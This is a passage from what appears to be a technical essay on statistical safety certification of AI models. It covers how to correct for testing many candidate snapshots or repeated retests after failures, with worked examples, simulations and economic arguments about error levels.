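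Benchmark prompts may be easy to recognise. Kaur found that prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. But a certificate based on test prompts applies to real requests only if the model responds to both in the same way, and that can't be determined from the p-value.

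## Choosing among candidate models and testing again after a failure

The all-must-pass rule needs no correction for the number of categories because a model can succeed only by passing in all of them. But a developer who tests many models has more chances to succeed. Suppose ten snapshots of a model never break the policy on hate, fraud or self-harm but are exactly at the 1% limit on weapons. Each has a 1.7% chance of passing the example suite. If their results are independent, there is a 16% chance that at least one passes. With a hundred snapshots, the chance is 82%.

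Zhang and colleagues simulated a search of this kind. Every candidate was slightly harmful, with an average score 0.0205 below the incumbent's, just beyond the tolerance of 0.02. Each had its own 2,048 test observations. With 100 candidates, a developer who released any model that passed at the 5% level released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. The individual tests worked as they should, since a binomial calculation gives each candidate a 3.6% chance of passing, which is below the 5% level.

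The simulated candidates were independent, but snapshots from one training run resemble each other and may answer the same prompts. A real search would therefore probably inflate the error less, though a developer can't know in advance by how much.

### A closed test over candidates

The remedy has two levels. With $p_{m,s}$ for the p-value of candidate $m$ in category $s$, the tester first reduces each candidate to its worst result:

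$$P_m = \max_s p_{m,s}.$$

The tester then runs the weighted Holm procedure on these values, with candidates in place of categories and a testing weight for each candidate.

If candidate $m$ is unsafe, the probability that $P_m \le t$ is at most $t$ for any level $t$, by the all-must-pass argument. $P_m$ is therefore a valid p-value for the hypothesis that candidate $m$ is unsafe in at least one category, so Holm's procedure keeps the chance that any unsafe candidate passes at or below 5%. This holds however the candidates' results depend on one another, so the candidates can share prompts and a judge.

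The correction doesn't depend on the number of categories. A developer with ten candidates and four categories runs forty tests but divides the 5% by at most ten. With a 1% limit, a candidate that has to pass at the starting level needs 528 clean prompts per category, compared with 299 if there is only one candidate and 757 if there are a hundred.

The guarantee covers all the certified candidates at once, so the developer can release whichever is fastest or most capable without further correction.

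### Three candidates

Suppose a developer tests three candidates on the example suite, with 600 prompts and a 1% limit in each category. These are the numbers of violations:

| Candidate | Hate | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0170 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0170 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.061 |

Tested alone at 5%, A and B would each pass. In a search over all three, the outcome depends on the plan:

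| Plan | Certified |
|---|---|
| Holm, equal weights | None |
| Holm, weight 3 on A and 1 on the others | A, B |
| Holm, weight 3 on C and 1 on the others | None |
| Fixed sequence A, B, C | A, B |
| Fixed sequence C, A, B | None |

With equal weights, each of the three candidates is first tested at the 1.67% level, and A and B narrowly fail. If the developer gives A more weight, A is first tested at 3% and passes. B is then tested at 2.5%, half of the total 5%, and also passes.

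These weights reflect which candidate the developer would most like to release, or thinks most likely to pass. They can't reflect the severity of harms, because every candidate faces the same four. A large weight on candidate A relaxes all of its category tests equally and makes the tests for B and C stricter.

Severity can go inside each candidate's p-value instead. If the severities $v_s$ are all at least 1, the tester can use

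$$P_m = \max_s v_s\, p_{m,s},$$

which has the same effect as capping each category's level at 5% divided by its severity. Candidate A's single weapons violation now counts as $6 \times 0.0170 = 0.102$, so A fails whatever its weight. B still has a value of 0.0170 and passes if the developer favours it. The closed test also limits the chance of certifying *any* candidate that is unsafe on weapons to 0.83%, however many candidates there are. To certify one, it has to reject the hypothesis that all the weapons-unsafe candidates are unsafe, and for each of them the multiplier cuts the chance of a false pass to a sixth.

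### ProxyGuard and StepCOPS

*ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) applies the two-level procedure to datasets instead of AI models. The candidates are substitutes, often synthetic, for data that researchers can't share. Each dataset must meet several requirements, such as limits on the prediction errors of models trained on it. *ProxyGuard* takes the largest p-value from each dataset's tests and applies Holm's procedure to those values.

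In their simulation of 20 candidates with three requirements each, accepting any candidate whose observed results were within the limits let an invalid one through in all 5,000 trials. Separate tests without a correction across candidates let one through in 44.0% of trials, and Holm's procedure did in 1.94%.

They also point out that one good candidate doesn't show that the process that produced it is reliable. To test the process, they count the candidates that Holm's procedure certifies and check whether that many would be likely if the process succeeded only, say, 80% of the time. If a developer splits the 5% equally between the two steps, ruling out an 80% success rate takes at least 17 independently trained models, all certified. That may be affordable for small fine-tuned models but is hardly affordable for frontier ones, and snapshots from a single training run don't count as independent.

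*StepCOPS* applies Holm's procedure to a pooled score. Its 24 candidate configurations combine six openly available models with two system prompts and two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. Three judge models score each response from 0 to 100. The pooled score is the median of the three scores minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest, so disagreement counts against the response.

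For each configuration, the developer uses a sample of 4,000 prompts to propose a floor that at least 90% of its scores should reach, then tests this claim on a separate sample of 2,500 prompts with an exact binomial test. The developer applies Holm's procedure across the 24 configurations and deploys the one with the highest certified floor.

Over 500 trials, the floor of the selected configuration was correct 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%. The certified floor averaged 1.5 points higher than with a plain division of the error level, and the procedure made no selection in 2.4% of trials instead of 5.6%. In one example, the tenth-smallest p-value was 0.002885. The threshold is 0.002083 under a plain division, but 0.003333 under Holm's method after nine certificates. The tenth configuration therefore passed, and the choice changed because this configuration had the highest floor.

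Selecting by average score would have been worse, because the configuration with the highest average ranked 18th of 24 on the score that 90% of its responses met or exceeded.

*StepCOPS* states that its guarantee applies to its jury's scores on its mixture of benchmarks, not to human judgements of safety or to actual harm. It adds that the guarantee doesn't cover individual topics and lapses if anyone changes the judges or the prompts. The most serious limit for a safety verdict is that the guarantee pools scores across topics. Safety benchmarks make up a fifth of the mixture, so a configuration could fall below its floor on 45% of the safety prompts and on none of the others, and the floor would still be correct because only 9% of all scores are below it. The two-level procedure in *ProxyGuard* doesn't allow this trade-off, so it is the better template for a suite of harm categories.

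### Choosing before the test

A developer can avoid the correction by choosing one candidate on development data and then testing only that one. Zhang and colleagues searched 441 blends of an old and a new model this way, froze the best blend, and tested it once on new data. None of the 4,000 trials in any of their settings released a harmful model.

The new data are essential unless the test corrects for the number of candidates. When Mahato and Dhungana picked the best of 20 invalid candidates and retested it on the same data, it passed 43.5% of the time. On fresh data it passed 3.1% of the time. On the original data with a correction for all 20 candidates, it passed 2.4% of the time.

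If a developer tests only one candidate and it fails, the developer has no certified model. The developer can instead test several candidates in an order set in advance, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. This can certify more than one model, and the chance of certifying any unsafe model is still at most 5%, because that would require certifying the first unsafe one in the order.

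This suits a developer who can adjust how readily a model refuses. The developer would test the strictest version first, move towards more permissive ones, and release the last version that passed. The guarantee holds even if the order doesn't match the models' true safety, but a bad order can end the test early, as it does when C comes first in the example.

### Testing a repaired model

A developer whose model fails will usually repair it and test it again. Retesting on the same prompts is risky because the repair may work only on those prompts. The risk depends on what the developer learned from the failure.

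Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, study a strict version in which the developer learns only whether each update passed. The developer may choose a different next update after a pass than after a failure, so ten tests give a tree of $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ possible models. The researchers run a weighted closed test over this tree and transfer an update's error level to later updates only if it passes.

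Most of the models in the tree never exist, because the developer follows only one path. The procedure still works because the threshold for the current model doesn't depend on the results other models would have had. In the reported experiments, recycling controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good updates than a plain division.

The tree is much smaller for a developer who stops at the first pass, because testing continues only after a failure. Ten attempts then involve only ten possible models, so dividing the 5% by ten is enough even if every attempt uses the same prompts.

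This no longer works if the tester reveals more than the verdict. If the developer also learns which of four categories failed, each failure has 15 possible patterns, so three attempts could involve 241 different models. An equal division among them would require 844 clean prompts per category, compared with 408 if the developer sees only the verdict. If the developer reads the failed responses, there are too many possible repairs to count, and the next test needs fresh prompts.

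Fresh prompts don't reset the total risk. Five independent attempts at 5% each give a developer with nothing but unsafe models up to a 23% chance of getting one certified. Zhang and colleagues treat a repair after a failed test as a new attempt, and suggest dividing a total error budget among the attempts in advance. One simple plan halves the level each time, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%:

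| Attempt | Error level | Clean prompts per category for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 437 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 505 |
| 4 | 0.3125% | 574 |
| 10 | 0.0049% | 988 |

The developer can make any number of attempts, but each one needs about 69 more clean prompts than the one before.

Medical software raises the same issue. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) treats a stream of updates as a single sequence of tests, because developers can propose software changes more easily and more often than new drugs. Updates can also make a model worse gradually. If each release may score up to 0.02 below the one before, the score can fall by 0.2 over ten releases without any of them failing a test. Comparing every model with the same fixed limit prevents this.

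### More prompts for the same model

Sometimes the developer wants to collect more data without changing the model. A tester might check a category against a 1% limit after 299, 473 and 628 prompts, and stop as soon as it passes. The category earns a certificate if it has no violations by the first check, at most one by the second, or at most two by the third. A category with a true violation rate of exactly 1% would then pass 9.3% of the time, because it gets three chances.

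A planned sequential design allows repeated checks without this inflation. The tester can use the e-value introduced earlier, which compares the limit with a lower rate chosen in advance, and update it after every prompt. If that lower rate is 0.1%, a clean response multiplies the e-value by about 1.009 and a violation divides it by ten. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the e-value of an unsafe category *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the tester can stop whenever it does. This freedom costs some extra prompts:

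| Violations | Prompts needed, number fixed in advance | Prompts needed, checking after every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

Each category can stop at a different time, and the model passes once every category's e-value has reached 20. If the lower rate is set at 0.1%, a category whose true rate is 0.5% will probably never pass, even though it is safe, because its e-value tends to shrink as the prompts accumulate.

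### Should testers correct at all?

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, derive the correction from economic incentives. In the February 2026 version, a regulator sets the rules and a company then decides whether a trial is worth its cost. The regulator wants a company that knows all its treatments are harmful to stay away. Suppose the company tests $J$ treatments at level $a$ and earns $b$ for each approval. Harmful treatments then bring in at most $Jab$ on average through lucky results. The trial isn't worth running if this is no more than its cost $C(J)$, so the regulator can set

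$$a = \frac{C(J)}{bJ}.$$

If the cost is the same however many treatments the company tests, the level must be divided by $J$, the number of treatments. If the cost is proportional to $J$, then $J$ cancels out and no correction is needed, because each extra chance of a lucky result costs the company as much as the first.

Real costs are usually somewhere in between. Viviano and colleagues use an estimate that 46% of the cost of a late-stage drug trial is fixed. They calculate that a significance level of 5% for one hypothesis should become 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three, and should never drop below 1.4%. Dividing 5% by the number of hypotheses gives 2.5% for two and 1.7% for three, and the level keeps falling towards zero as more are added.

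Automated safety tests are close to the fixed-cost case. Once a developer has the prompts and the judge, testing another snapshot takes little more than computing time, which is a reason to apply nearly the full correction. That reason is weaker if each attempt needs new prompts, human labels and weeks of retraining.

The level also depends on the size of the reward. If a test costs \$100,000 and a release is worth \$1 billion, the formula gives a level of 0.01% for a single candidate, which requires 917 clean prompts per category. These amounts are invented, but they suggest that the usual 5% may be too lenient for cheap tests of valuable models, even with only one candidate.

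The formula assumes that the company earns more with every approval, but a developer choosing among snapshots usually needs only one. Viviano and colleagues show that when one approval is enough, the regulator should limit the chance of approving any treatment when all of them are harmful, which is close to the family-wise guarantee.

A more serious reason for caution is that the rules in this model prevent harm by discouraging companies that know their treatments are harmful. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that the best rules may not discourage a company that thinks its treatment is probably good but possibly harmful. Most AI developers presumably believe their repaired model is safe, so high testing costs won't stop them from testing it. Costs alone are therefore a poor reason to drop the correction for a severe harm.

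The case against correcting is still strong. Niehaus and colleagues note that across all the FDA's decisions, the chance of at least one false approval is about 100%. If the agency tried to keep that chance at 5%, it would almost never approve anything. It also seems unfair to hold a properly repaired model to a stricter standard because an earlier version failed.

The evidence partly supports this objection. When a repaired model passes a test on fresh prompts, the result is just as strong as if no other model had come before it. But the earlier failures affect how plausible it is that the repair worked. Suppose that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 5%. If half of a developer's candidates are safe, about 5% of those that pass are unsafe. If only one in fifty is safe, as a long run of failures might indicate, 73% of those that pass are unsafe. The correction guards against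 the second kind of developer even if the tester doesn't know which kind the developer is.

The release decision is a reasonable boundary for a family of tests. Snapshots and repairs that compete for the same release belong in one family because each gives the developer another chance to get that release approved. A coding assistant and a medical chatbot with separate release decisions belong in separate families.

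The tester should also hold the prompts and record every attempt, because any correction is meaningless if the developer reports only the successful one. MLCommons can do this for AILuminate's official test because the prompts are confidential. Practice runs on other prompts don't need to count, since they are only part of development.
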